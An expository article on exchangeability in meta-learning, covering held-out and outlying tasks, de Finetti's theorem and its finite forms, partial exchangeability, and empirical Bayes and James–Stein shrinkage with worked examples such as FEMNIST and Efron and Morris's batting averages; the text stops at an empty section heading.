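# Exchangeability in Meta-Learning, and What Happens on Outlying Tasks

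## Learning across tasks, and what makes a held-out task an outlier

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many separate learning problems so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. An ordinary handwriting recogniser learns a single job from a large set of labelled images, whereas a meta-learning recogniser trains on thousands of writers, one at a time, and learns a procedure for adjusting to a new writer. Given a few labelled letters in an unfamiliar hand, it should be able to read the rest. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the usual reasons for this approach. Many problems come with too few examples to learn from scratch, and training afresh for a problem that closely resembles the last one can take too much time and computing power.

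Whether the recogniser will read the new writer's handwriting depends on how that writer relates to the writers in the training set. The usual mathematical guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the new writer could have traded places with any writer in the training set without changing any probability. If this assumption fails, the guarantees no longer apply as they stand. Even when it holds, they may be of little use to a writer whose handwriting is very unusual.

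Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, set up this problem with FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset sorted by writer. Each of the roughly 3,500 writers is a task, meaning one learning problem with its own data distribution. They split the writers at random into 2,509 for training, 538 for validation and 538 for testing. For each writer, the recogniser receives adaptation examples, which are one random image of every character that the writer produced. (Most papers call these the "support set", but "support" means something else in probability theory.) The recogniser then labels other images by the same writer, the query examples, and its accuracy on them is its score for the task. Meta-training is the process of working through the training writers. The test writers, who play no part in it, are held-out tasks, and scoring the system on them is meta-testing. The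 best methods that Setlur and colleagues tried labelled about 94.7 percent of the query examples correctly.

More formally, *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (2023) defines a task as a distribution of inputs, a distribution of labels given an input, and a loss function, which sets the penalty for each mistake. Handwriting tasks can differ in all three. One person uses a thick felt pen, another writes ones that anyone else would read as sevens, and a bank minds a misread digit more than a misread letter. The tasks are assumed to come from a probability distribution, called the task distribution. *Bayesian Meta-Learning for Improving Generalizability of Health Prediction Models* (2023) takes this set-up from the learning theorist Jonathan Baxter, who called the distribution an "environment". In that paper, a task might be to predict one subtype of stroke from patients' records.

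### Exchangeable is weaker than independent

A sequence of random quantities is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each one comes separately from the same distribution. It is exchangeable when its joint probability stays the same under any reordering. For n items and every permutation π of their positions,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)).

Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable. The converse fails, and the exceptions matter, because they include the cases in which past items carry information about future ones. Korshunova (2020), in *BRUNO*, a thesis on exchangeable neural networks, uses a coin to make the point. Someone believes a coin to be fair, tosses it 100 times and sees 90 heads. If the tosses really are independent, each with probability one half, the next toss is still an even bet. Common sense favours heads. The better assumption is that the tosses are independent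 once the coin's bias is fixed, and since nobody knows the bias, every toss is evidence about it and so about the next toss. The order of heads and tails makes no difference, so the tosses are exchangeable without being independent. (De Finetti's theorem runs the other way: any infinite exchangeable sequence has this form, with some hidden quantity in the place of the bias.)

Random shuffling can also make a list exchangeable. A list of all the FEMNIST writers in random order is exchangeable, whatever the writers are like and however the dataset's makers found them. Its entries are not independent, because each writer can appear only once, but this doesn't matter for arguments that rely only on exchangeability.

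*Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that uses exchangeability to derive a guarantee. Suppose a system trains on t tasks and is then tested on one more. Because all t + 1 tasks are exchangeable, the expected error on the extra task equals the expected error on training task i if the system had trained on the extra task instead of task i. This holds for every i, so the expected error on the extra task also equals the average of these expected errors over the t training tasks. In each term of that average, the system is tested on a task that was left out of its training.

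Aliakbarpour and colleagues close that remaining gap with differential privacy, a property of procedures whose output hardly changes when one participant's data change. If the average error on the training tasks is at most α for every set of tasks that the task distribution can produce, then the expected error on the new task is at most e^ε·α + δ. Here ε and δ measure how much one participant can change the output. The proof relies on exchangeability to swap the new task with a training task. With α at 5 percent, ε at 0.1 and δ negligible, the bound is about 5.5 percent.

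### Symmetry within a task and symmetry across tasks

Handwriting data has two layers, letters within a writer and writers within the collection, and an assumption of exchangeability can apply to either. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use the term hierarchical exchangeability when it holds at both layers, so that swapping whole groups, or observations within a group, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Swapping individual observations between groups can change it. In their example, a study samples classrooms in a city and then several children in each. Children in the same classroom tend to resemble each other, so the pooled list of children is not exchangeable, even though the classrooms are and the children within each classroom are.

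Members of a population are often exchangeable within groups but not across them. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) gives the example of exam results, where students may be exchangeable within a school but not between schools. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, treats an electorate divided by sex or age in the same way. The same problem arises for the recogniser if the training writers are all office workers and the new writer is seven years old. The child's few labelled letters are a fair sample of the child's handwriting, but we can no longer justify reasoning from the office workers to the child.

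In the reverse case, every writer, including the new one, is drawn at random from one population, but each copies out a long text in one sitting and tires. The writers are exchangeable, but the letters within each text are not, because the later ones are messier. A recogniser that adapts on the early letters will therefore face messier queries. This failure is milder for a meta-learner. If the training writers also tire, and meta-training also adapts on early letters and uses late ones as queries, whole tasks are still exchangeable and the system can learn to allow for the drift.

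When exchangeability across tasks fails, only the new task's own adaptation examples are reliably informative about it, and a handful of them supports very little. For example, conformal prediction puts a range around a prediction, assuming only that the examples are exchangeable. Its standard split form needs at least 19 labelled examples, beyond those used to fit the model, to give a finite 95 percent range for a numerical answer.

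Differences in sample size can also break the symmetry across tasks, even when all the tasks come from one population. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) consider a new group with a few observations already available, which is nearly the situation of a meta-learner with its adaptation examples. If an analyst decides in advance to stop at, say, five observations for the new group, while the sizes of the other groups vary, the new group's dataset can be distinguished by its size alone, and the datasets are no longer exchangeable. To fix this, they randomly pick a "donor" from the groups with more than five observations, assign its size to the new group, and treat the five observations as the first part of a dataset of that size. They then exclude the donor from the calculation.

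This restores the guarantee if it is also true that a group's size carries no information about how its data behave. That condition would fail if fast, careless writers filled more pages than others. Setlur and colleagues mostly avoid this problem in their use of FEMNIST, because each training and test writer supplies one adaptation example per character.

### Rare draws, shifted draws and draws from outside

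Exchangeability across tasks, then, is what connects a held-out task to the training tasks, and an outlying task is a held-out task that is unlike them. The word covers situations that differ a good deal in what remains of a guarantee, and a short inequality helps to keep them apart. Let P be the training task distribution and Q the distribution that the held-out task comes from, and let M be the largest value of Q(task)/P(task) over all tasks. Then

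average error under Q ≤ M × average error under P,

because no task counts more than M times as heavily under Q as it did under P.

In the first case, a writer with a severe tremor belongs to the same population as everyone else but is rare within it. Exchangeability holds, and so does the guarantee, but the guarantee covers the average over all writers. Lee and colleagues stress that the coverage of their prediction ranges is also an average and need not hold for test points with particular features. *Generalisation bounds for exchangeable data*, an undated research note, describes this limit in terms of risk. A fixed model's long-run average error is a single number for one i.i.d. source, but for an exchangeable process it is random because it depends on which source was drawn.

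For a group that makes up a share p of the population, M is 1/p. The FEMNIST accuracy corresponds to an average error of 5.3 percent. If one writer in a hundred is shaky, the recogniser could misread every character those writers write, and this would add only one percentage point to the average error. With an average error of 5.3 percent, the inequality rules out total failure only for groups larger than about one writer in nineteen. Testing may not expose the problem either, because a style that one writer in a thousand has would turn up in about two or three of the 2,509 training writers and, more likely than not, in none of the 538 test writers.

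A rare draw can also be a task of a kind that never occurred in training. Setlur and colleagues built a second benchmark from photographs of shoes, where each task is to pick out the shoes that have a given pair of attributes. With 1,000 training tasks, 16 of the attribute pairs in the test tasks had not appeared in training. The test tasks were still in-distribution because they came from the same sampling procedure as the training tasks, so novelty alone does not indicate that the distribution has changed.

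The held-out task may instead come from a shifted distribution with the same support (the region where a distribution gives positive probability). Every kind of task that can occur could also have occurred in training, but at a different rate. *Exploring intra-task relations to improve meta-learning algorithms* (2023) provides an example, using an image dataset with 150 classes in 15 clusters. A random task requires the system to distinguish classes from anywhere in the dataset, while a hard task takes all its classes from a single cluster. One meta-learner was trained on an even mixture of the two, then tested with varying proportions of hard tasks. If every test task is hard, M is 2, so an average error of 5 percent under training conditions still guarantees an average error of at most 10 percent under the new ones.

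The strength of the guarantee depends on M, which can be enormous. Another meta-learner in the same work trained only on random tasks. Hard tasks are technically within its support, because five random classes can all fall in one cluster by chance. If each cluster held ten classes, that would happen about once in 156,000 draws. If this system were tested only on hard tasks, its guarantee would be about 156,000 times weaker, too weak to put any useful limit on an error rate.

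Outside the support, M is infinite. Suppose a recogniser was trained only on writers who used the Latin alphabet and now has to learn Georgian letters. Its errors on such tasks had zero weight in the average that the guarantee controls, so the guarantee does not limit them. Test tasks can fall outside the support even when there are very many training tasks. The image benchmark *mini*ImageNet has 64 training classes, which can form over 900 million ordered five-class tasks, but none of them contains a class used in the test tasks.

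Meta-learning methods can still do well on held-out tasks without a guarantee. The methods that Setlur and colleagues ran on *mini*ImageNet scored between 76 and 78 percent with five adaptation examples per class, where guessing would give 20 percent. Something carried over from the training classes, but we can't tell from the assumption of exchangeable tasks what it was or when it will stop carrying over.

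### A judgement about how the tasks came in

A page of shaky letters may be a one-in-a-thousand draw from the population that supplied the training writers, or it may be an ordinary draw from a hospital ward where most people write like that. The recogniser makes the same mistakes either way, but the average guarantee holds in the first case and is much weaker in the second. We can't tell from the page alone which case applies, because exchangeability is a property of a joint distribution over many tasks, and a single task is only one outcome.

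Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, go further. Following the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, they treat exchangeability as an expression of the information held by the person making the prediction, not a description of the physical process. Their example is an urn of fixed but unknown composition. Someone who judges the order of the draws uninformative will reason as though the composition had first been chosen at random, even though it was not.

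Rougier describes treating a population as exchangeable as an even more deliberate choice, to ignore everything about its members except the values in the sample. He thinks this is often convenient and sometimes fairer. The choice becomes hard to defend once someone knows a relevant fact. If an analyst learns that the new writer is seven years old, and thinks that age affects handwriting, she no longer regards that writer as interchangeable with the office workers.

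Whether to judge tasks exchangeable depends on how they were collected, even if one rejects the subjective reading. A random split guarantees exchangeability only for the things it shuffles. Setlur and colleagues shuffled writers, and each writer is a task. The *mini*ImageNet split shuffled classes, so every test task still consists entirely of classes that no training task contains. Even the FEMNIST shuffle covers only the writers already in the dataset. Anyone who applies the guarantee to a person who picks up the device next year has to argue that the new user comes from the same population as the old ones. The health-prediction work tests its models in both situations, first with all tasks from one patient population and then with fine-tuning on patients from another. The second population may have the same kinds of patient in different proportions, or it may have kinds that the first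 one lacked. Finding out which requires knowing about the hospitals and their referrals, and records from one new patient group would not be enough.

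## De Finetti's theorem, 1930s to 1980

Judging a sequence exchangeable means assuming only that its order carries no information. De Finetti proved that, if the sequence could continue forever, this assumption amounts to a complete statistical model with a hidden distribution. He presented the result at a congress in Bologna in 1928, published a longer version in 1930, and extended it from yes-or-no outcomes to real numbers in 1937. Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated the congress paper into English in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*.

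De Finetti begins with trials that either succeed or fail. Tosses of a coin are exchangeable if someone always throws it in the same way. A marksman's shots are not exchangeable, because he improves with practice and later tires. Rainy days aren't either, because they come in spells. De Finetti also offers a practical test. If a regularity appears in the order of the results, and some feature of the process would probably make it appear again in a second run, then the order carries information and the trials are not exchangeable.

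### The hidden bias of a coin

Take an infinite exchangeable sequence of coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. By the theorem, there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n, any particular sequence with s heads has probability

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dμ(p).

The right-hand side describes an imagined experiment in which someone picks a bias p from μ, then flips a coin with that bias n times. Bayesian statisticians call μ the prior. To predict the next flip, they multiply μ at each value of p by p^s (1 − p)^(n−s), rescale the result to add up to 1, and average p over the resulting distribution.

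*The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023), a set of McGill University course notes, proves the theorem by treating the n flips as the start of a much longer run of N flips. Suppose S of the N flips are heads. By exchangeability, every arrangement of S heads among N places is equally likely, so the first n flips behave like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn with S red balls and N − S blue ones. If N is 10 and S is 7, the chance that the first two flips are both heads is 7/10 × 6/9, or about 0.467. If N is 1,000 and S is 700, it is 700/1,000 × 699/999, or about 0.4898, which is close to the 0.49 for two independent flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7.

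As N grows, removing a few balls matters less and less, and the probability of a particular sequence with s heads approaches r^s (1 − r)^(n−s), where r is the fraction S/N. S is unknown, so we average over its possible values. The distribution of r converges to μ as N increases.

The hidden p is therefore the long-run proportion of heads, which anyone could observe with enough flips. De Finetti also showed that the probabilities of observable events determine μ. The probability that the first m flips are all heads equals the average of p^m under μ, and only one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has a given list of these averages for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

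### An urn with no bias to find

In the Pólya urn, the hidden proportion doesn't exist at the start. The urn begins with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After r reds in n draws, the urn holds r + 1 red balls out of n + 2, so the chance of red on the next draw is (r + 1)/(n + 2). After eight reds in ten draws, that chance is 9/12, or 0.75.

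Each draw changes the odds for all the later ones, but the order of the colours doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and blue, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Any sequence of n draws with r reds has probability r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!. Multiplying by the number of such sequences gives 1/(n + 1), so every count of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. The long-run fraction of reds is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and this distribution is μ. Someone who sees only the colours can't tell the urn from a coin whose bias was drawn from a uniform distribution before the first flip.

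De Finetti derived the same formula in 1928 without an urn, by assuming that all frequencies were equally likely. He complained that people used it too freely, since it is "valid only in this very special case".

### From coin flips to whole distributions

A handwritten letter has many more than two possible values, so a single number p cannot describe how a person writes. Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, proved the general theorem, in which a whole probability distribution F takes the place of p. For an infinite exchangeable sequence X₁, X₂, … and any sets A₁, …, Aₙ of possible values,

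P(X₁ in A₁, …, Xₙ in Aₙ) = ∫ F(A₁) × … × F(Aₙ) dπ(F).

The sequence behaves as if someone first drew F from π and then drew the items i.i.d. from F. Fortini and Petrone explain that F is again a long-run quantity, the limit of the observed frequencies of all the possible values.

Hewitt and Savage worked with compact Hausdorff spaces, such as the space of images with a fixed number of pixels and a limited range of brightness. Their argument is geometric. Exchangeable laws form a convex set, because a mixture of two exchangeable laws is again exchangeable. The i.i.d. laws are the corners of this set, because no i.i.d. law is a mixture of other exchangeable laws. Any exchangeable law is a mixture of i.i.d. laws, just as any point in a filled triangle is a weighted average of the corners. This general form matters for meta-learning because the items can be entire tasks as well as letters.

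### Finite collections

These proofs assume that the sequence could go on forever. Diaconis (1977), in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability*, gave a minimal example of how the theorem can fail for a finite sequence. An urn holds one red and one blue ball, and someone draws both without replacement. Red then blue and blue then red each have probability one half, so the draws are exchangeable. If they were also a mixture of i.i.d. draws with a hidden proportion p of red, the average of p² would be zero because two reds never occur, so p would have to be 0. But two blues never occur either, so p would also have to be 1, and therefore no such mixture exists.

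Negative dependence causes the problem. In a mixture of i.i.d. draws with two outcomes, the covariance of any two draws equals the variance of p, so it is never negative. Korshunova identifies this positive correlation as what makes it possible to learn from earlier items. Drawing without replacement creates negative correlation, because each red ball removed from the urn makes the next draw less likely to be red. The shuffled list of FEMNIST writers has the same negative dependence.

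In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and Freedman bounded how far a finite exchangeable sequence can be from a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. They measured the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If n items are exchangeable, the distribution of the first k is within k(k − 1)/(2n) of some mixture of i.i.d. sequences. If each item has only c possible values, the distance is also at most ck/n.

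Published versions of these bounds differ by a factor of two because some authors double the distance, so that it runs from 0 to 2. Diaconis and Freedman's abstract gives k(k − 1)/n and 2ck/n, which are on the doubled scale. Tang (2023), in *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*, uses the scale from 0 to 1 and gives half those values. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, define the doubled distance but give k(k − 1)/2n, which is the bound for the scale from 0 to 1.

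The urn with two balls shows that this combination can't be right. The real draws never produce two balls of the same colour, whereas any i.i.d. mixture does so with probability at least one half, and a fair coin with probability exactly one half. The distance is therefore 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, which equals k(k − 1)/2n with k = n = 2. On the doubled scale the distance is 1, twice the printed bound.

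For FEMNIST, n is 3,585, so the distance for the first ten writers on a shuffled list is at most 90/7,170, or about 0.013. For the first 100 writers this bound exceeds 1 and is useless, but for a feature with two values, such as whether the writing is shaky, the other bound gives 200/3,585, or about 0.056. Neither bound is informative for all 2,509 training writers. Tighter bounds would not help much, because the training writers make up 70 percent of the list and, according to *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025), the gap between drawing with and without replacement from an urn with equal numbers of two colours grows roughly in proportion to the fraction sampled.

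The bound is smaller if the FEMNIST writers are a random sample from a large population. For a population of 60 million, the bound for the training writers and one new writer is about 0.05, or below 0.0001 for a feature with two values. An "infinite" supply of tasks is a convenient approximation of a supply this large. The argument that swaps a held-out task with a training task doesn't need such a supply, because it works for any finite set of exchangeable tasks, but it doesn't provide a hidden distribution.

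Even when the total variation distance is small, the relative error in the probability of a rare event can be large. With a distance of 0.013, an event with probability 0.001 under the i.i.d. mixture could have probability 0.014 in reality. Ye, Bergh and Datta (2026), in *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure*, describe a stronger inequality that goes back to Freedman. No event involving the first k items can be more than n^k (n − k)!/n! times as probable in reality as under the mixture. For ten of the 3,585 writers this factor is about 1.013, so a group of ten with probability 0.001 under the mixture has probability at most about 0.00101 on the shuffled list. Ye and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of possible values, the error in bounds of this type can shrink like k/n, rather than k²/n as in earlier versions.

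### Applying the theorem twice

In meta-learning, the theorem applies both to the examples within a task and to the tasks themselves. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) applies it to the examples used for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In Fan's set-up, a task f comes from a prior distribution, and the examples, which are input-label pairs, are i.i.d. given f. Exchangeability of the examples within a task justifies this set-up.

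To bring in the other layer, suppose that there is no end to the supply of writers or to the letters each could produce. Suppose also that the data are hierarchically exchangeable, in writers and in each writer's letters. Each writer i then has a hidden distribution fᵢ, from which that writer's letters are i.i.d. As Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, emphasise, this hidden quantity is a function of the infinite sequence of observations. Swapping two writers therefore swaps their distributions too, so f₁, f₂, … is itself an exchangeable sequence. A second application of the theorem gives a hidden distribution Π over writers, and the result is a model with three levels:

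- Π comes from a distribution λ.
- The tasks f₁, f₂, … are i.i.d. from Π.
- The examples xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂, … of task i are i.i.d. from fᵢ.

As one formula, for discrete examples,

P(all data) = ∫ [ ∏ᵢ ∫ ∏ⱼ f(xᵢⱼ) dΠ(f) ] dλ(Π).

Π is the task distribution, and λ describes uncertainty about which distribution it is. What counts as an example depends on the data. Ye and Namkoong apply the theorem to whole documents, or to pairs of a question and an answer, and not to the words inside them, whose order plainly matters. (Their networks, trained on exchangeable sequences, belong to a later line of work.)

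A small case shows how training tasks help with a new one. Suppose one mint makes only fair coins, and another makes two-headed and two-tailed coins in equal numbers. A collection of coins comes entirely from one of these mints, each equally likely. Here a coin is a task, a flip is an example and a mint is a possible Π. If a coin from the collection lands heads once, and we know nothing else, the chance of heads on its next flip is 0.75.

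Now suppose we have already flipped five other coins from the collection ten times each, and each coin landed the same way all ten times. Five fair coins would do this about once in 35 trillion attempts. The collection almost certainly came from the mint that makes trick coins, so after one head the new coin is almost certain to land heads again. A single adaptation example is now enough, because we learned from the training coins what kinds of coin to expect.

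But suppose the new coin lands heads and then tails. The trick mint can't make such a coin, so the model now puts all its probability on the fair mint, which implies that the five training coins were fair and the one-in-35-trillion coincidence occurred. A wider λ would avoid this conclusion if it included a mint that makes mostly trick coins and an occasional fair one, because the new coin would then be a rare draw. If the new coin came from a different mint than the other five, no choice of λ can represent what happened, because every coin in an exchangeable collection shares the same Π.

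### Tasks in known groups

Often we know in advance that the tasks are of different kinds, like the office workers and the seven-year-olds, and judge them exchangeable only within each kind. De Finetti called this weaker symmetry partial exchangeability.

The corresponding theorem gives each group its own hidden distribution. With two groups, tasks f₁, f₂, … from office workers and g₁, g₂, … from children behave as if someone drew a pair (Π_office, Π_child) from a joint distribution λ, then drew the f's i.i.d. from Π_office and the g's i.i.d. from Π_child. How much we can learn about the children's handwriting from the office workers' depends on how λ links the two distributions. If λ always makes them equal, all the tasks are exchangeable. If λ makes them independent, the office workers' tasks provide no information about the children's. Most practical cases lie in between, and shrinkage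 estimators, which pull each group's estimate towards a common value, share a limited amount of information between groups.

Suppose the training set contains only office workers. A million more of them would give a precise estimate of Π_office but no information about how Π_child relates to it, so a prediction about the first child depends on how λ links the two. Training on many groups gives more evidence about a new group. If a system has trained on pupils from 200 schools, and the schools are also exchangeable, then the theorem applies a third time, and a new school relates to the 200 as a new writer relates to the training writers. Exchangeability of the schools is a substantial extra assumption, since schools that agree to share data may not be typical.

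(Diaconis and Freedman also used the name "partial exchangeability" in 1980 for something else, a condition on sequences that move between states. *Proof of the Diaconis--Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (2024) concerns that condition and has nothing to do with groups of tasks.)

If an analyst knows how the tasks differ in frequency, a weaker symmetry may be enough. Tang studies weighted exchangeability, in which the joint probability is a symmetric function multiplied by a separate weight for each item. Suppose shaky writing is 100 times as common, relative to other writing, in a hospital ward as among the training writers, and nothing else differs. The ward's writers and the training writers can then share one hidden distribution, adjusted for the ward by giving shaky writing a weight of 100. For infinite sequences, such a shared distribution exists if the ratio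 of smallest to largest weight, summed over all items, is infinite. A ratio that never falls below 1/100 meets this condition. But the analyst has to supply the weights, and they must be positive, so the method doesn't cover tasks that could never have occurred in training.

### What remains to be settled

If tasks form an infinite exchangeable sequence, the training tasks and the held-out task come from the same Π. Every training task is then evidence about Π, which gives a meta-learner a reason to learn it. Theorists also lose little by assuming i.i.d. tasks, because a guarantee that holds with at least 95 percent probability for every fixed Π also holds with at least 95 percent probability when Π is random.

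The theorem doesn't specify the distribution Π or the prior λ over it. Fortini and Petrone point out that someone still has to choose a specific probability law in applications. The data can only partly correct a poor choice. However many tasks we collect, they all come from a single Π, so we can learn about Π from them but have only one draw from λ.

Exchangeability does not determine how fast learning happens. Draws from a Pólya urn are exchangeable whether it starts with one ball of each colour or 100. After eight reds in ten draws, the chance of another red is 0.75 for the smaller urn and 108/210, or about 0.51, for the larger one.

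Learning can also fail permanently. De Finetti noted in 1928 that, as trials accumulate, predictions approach the observed frequency unless μ gives no probability to the values around it. If μ is uniform between 0 and 0.5 and a coin keeps landing heads 80 percent of the time, the predicted chance of heads rises towards 0.5 and never passes it. Such a model is misspecified, meaning its prior gives no probability to the process that produced the data. The same can happen with tasks if λ excludes the task distribution they come from.

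Finally, the theorem takes the judgement of symmetry as given. Suppose an analyst treats a novice marksman's shots as exchangeable and uses the formula from the small urn. The marksman misses 50 times while he learns, then hits 50 times in a row. The formula puts his chance of hitting the next shot at 51/102, or one half, though anyone who watched him would expect a hit. It would give the same answer if the hits and misses had alternated, because it uses only their totals, and no calculation from totals alone can show the analyst that the order mattered.

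## Shrinkage estimators, 1955 to 1980: pooling helps on average and can hurt the atypical case

De Finetti's theorem does not specify the task distribution. In the 1950s statisticians began to estimate it from the tasks themselves and to use the estimate as a prior for each task, an approach known as empirical Bayes. In the simplest problems, the only unknown in each task is its mean, and the method shrinks each task's own estimate towards the centre of the group.

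In 1956 Herbert Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, considered an estimation problem that keeps recurring. Each time, a hidden value comes from the same unknown distribution, and the statistician sees only a noisy observation of it. Take drivers, each with a personal accident rate, and suppose that yearly accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For a driver with x accidents, the estimate of the rate with the smallest expected squared error is

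(x + 1) × P(x + 1) / P(x),

where P(x) is the share of all drivers who have x accidents. The distribution of accident rates has dropped out of the formula, so the statistician needs only the counts.

Suppose that out of 1,000 drivers, 800 had no accident last year, 160 had one and 30 had two. The estimated rate is 160/800 = 0.2 for a driver with a clean record and 2 × 30/160 = 0.375 for a driver with one accident, whereas their own records alone would give 0 and 1. But if a single driver had five accidents and nobody had six, the formula gives that driver 6 × 0/1 = 0, the lowest possible estimate. Robbins showed that the estimate for any fixed count converges as the number of drivers grows, but there are always few drivers at the highest count seen so far.

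### The James–Stein estimator

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, assumed no task distribution at all. He took several unknown means, each with one normally distributed observation, and asked whether anything could beat the obvious method of estimating each mean by its own observation. With three or more means, something always does, if the score is the total squared error. James and Stein gave a simple formula in 1961. For N observations z₁, …, z_N with noise variance 1, the estimate of the i-th mean is

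(1 − (N − 2)/S) × zᵢ, where S = z₁² + … + z_N².

This pulls every estimate towards zero. A variant pulls towards the average of the observations instead and needs at least four means.

A textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, explains the formula as a Bayes rule with an estimated prior. If the means come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A, the best rule multiplies each observation by 1 − 1/(A + 1). A is unknown, but (N − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(A + 1). The estimated spread of all the tasks therefore determines how strongly each observation is pulled toward 0. With ten tasks and A = 1, the expected total error is 10 without pooling, 5 with the best rule and 6 with the James–Stein formula.

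James and Stein's theorem holds for every fixed set of means, so it doesn't need exchangeable tasks. However, it covers only the total error across tasks, and the improvement can be tiny. If ten means are all zero, pooling cuts the expected total error from 10 to 2. If nine are zero and the tenth is 20, the expected total error is about 9.8, because the tenth task inflates the sum of squares S, which weakens the shrinkage of the other nine. One outlying task can therefore remove nearly all the benefit of pooling for the typical tasks.

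### Eighteen batters and Roberto Clemente

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used shrinkage to predict 18 major league players' batting averages (the share of attempts that were hits) for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 attempts. They included Roberto Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter and they expected the method to work badly for an extreme player. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 attempts.

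Efron and Morris first rescaled the averages so that each had noise variance of about 1. They then used the formula to keep only 21 percent of each player's distance from the group average, attributing the rest to luck. The formula's total squared error was 5.01, against 17.56 for predicting that each player's average would stay the same. Its predictions were closer for 15 of the 18 players.

Clemente was one of the three players whose pooled estimates were less accurate than their own early averages. He began at .400, his pooled estimate was .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. The pooled estimate missed by .056 and his early average by .054. The errors were nearly the same because his start had been lucky as well as skilful. One season can't show how much pooling generally hurts a player like him.

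Another textbook chapter, *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, reports a simulation that treats the players' later averages as their true averages and generates 1,000 artificial starts of 90 attempts each. Clemente's root mean square error was .049 without pooling and .077 with it, and all 1,000 of his pooled estimates were too low. Pooling still reduced the total squared error from .0384 to .0235. It made the estimates worse for four players, the two with the highest true averages and the two with the lowest.

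Thurman Munson's record shows why the formula cannot simply exempt extreme players. He started at .178, near the bottom of the list, and then hit .316. Pooling moved his estimate to .244 and nearly halved his error. After 45 attempts, he and Clemente both looked atypical, but most of Munson's distance from the average was luck.

An analyst needs information from outside the 45 attempts to tell them apart. Clemente had led the league in hitting over several previous years, so a baseball fan would not have judged him exchangeable with the other 17 players. When such information is available for every task, the analyst can use it to set the value each score is pulled towards. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* does this for the kidney function of 157 volunteers, which declines with age. One volunteer aged 55 scored −0.01, while the line fitted to everyone's age and score predicts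 −1.46 at that age. Pulling the score towards that line, rather than towards the overall average, gives about −0.45. The analyst then has to judge only the deviations from the line exchangeable, so old age alone no longer makes a volunteer an outlier.

### The arithmetic for one outlying task

The harm to a single task is easiest to calculate when the prior is already fixed. Suppose that task means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and that each task supplies one observation with noise variance 1. The best estimate is half the observation. For a task with mean θ, the error is half the noise minus half of θ, so the expected squared error is

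0.25 + 0.25θ².

The average of θ² over the task distribution is 1, so the average error with pooling is 0.5, half that of the raw observation. Pooling increases the expected error when θ² > 3, or |θ| > 1.73, which is true of about 8 percent of tasks. At θ = 5 the expected error is 6.5, against 1 without pooling. Tasks at least this far from the centre occur about once in 1.7 million draws and add less than 0.00001 to the average error.

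The formula also gives the exact average error when the task distribution shifts. If held-out tasks come from N(0, 4) instead, the average of θ² is 4 and the average error is 1.25, so pooling is worse than estimating each task separately. The inequality with M gives no bound on this error, because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit as θ increases.

A system that learned its prior from training tasks has fixed that prior before it meets a new task. The James–Stein estimator is slightly safer for an outlier because the outlier's own observation enters S, the sum of squared observations, and a larger S means less shrinkage. Suppose that observations have unit variance, one task of N has mean θ, and the rest have mean zero. S is then roughly N + θ², and the outlier's estimate is pulled toward zero by about Nθ/(N + θ²). This pull is largest at θ = √N, where it equals √N/2, and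 it fades for more distant tasks. Squaring the largest pull gives N/4, and Efron and Morris say the pooled estimate of one mean can be roughly that many times worse than its own observation. That is 4.5 for 18 tasks and 250 for 1,000, so the estimator gives an outlier little protection in a large pool.

More data from the outlying task help much more. With ten observations, their average has noise variance 0.1, and the best estimate moves it only 1/11 of the way to zero. The expected error is

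(10/11)² × 0.1 + (1/11)² × θ² = 0.083 + 0.0083θ².

For the outlying task at θ = 5, this is about 0.29, still nearly three times the 0.10 it would be without pooling. But the excess error has fallen from 5.5 to 0.19. More tasks now lose from pooling, because the break-even point has moved in to θ ≈ 1.45. About 15 percent of tasks lie beyond it, though most lose very little. The average gain has also shrunk, from 50 percent to 9 percent.

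Efron and Morris's second example shows the same effect in real data. They estimated toxoplasmosis infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador, where sample sizes varied widely. One city's rate was 29 percent above what its age profile predicted, with a standard error of 30 points, and pooling reduced the excess to 3.5 percent. Another city's rate was 21 percent above its prediction, with a standard error of 4 points, and pooling reduced the excess only to 19 percent.

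### Capping the pull

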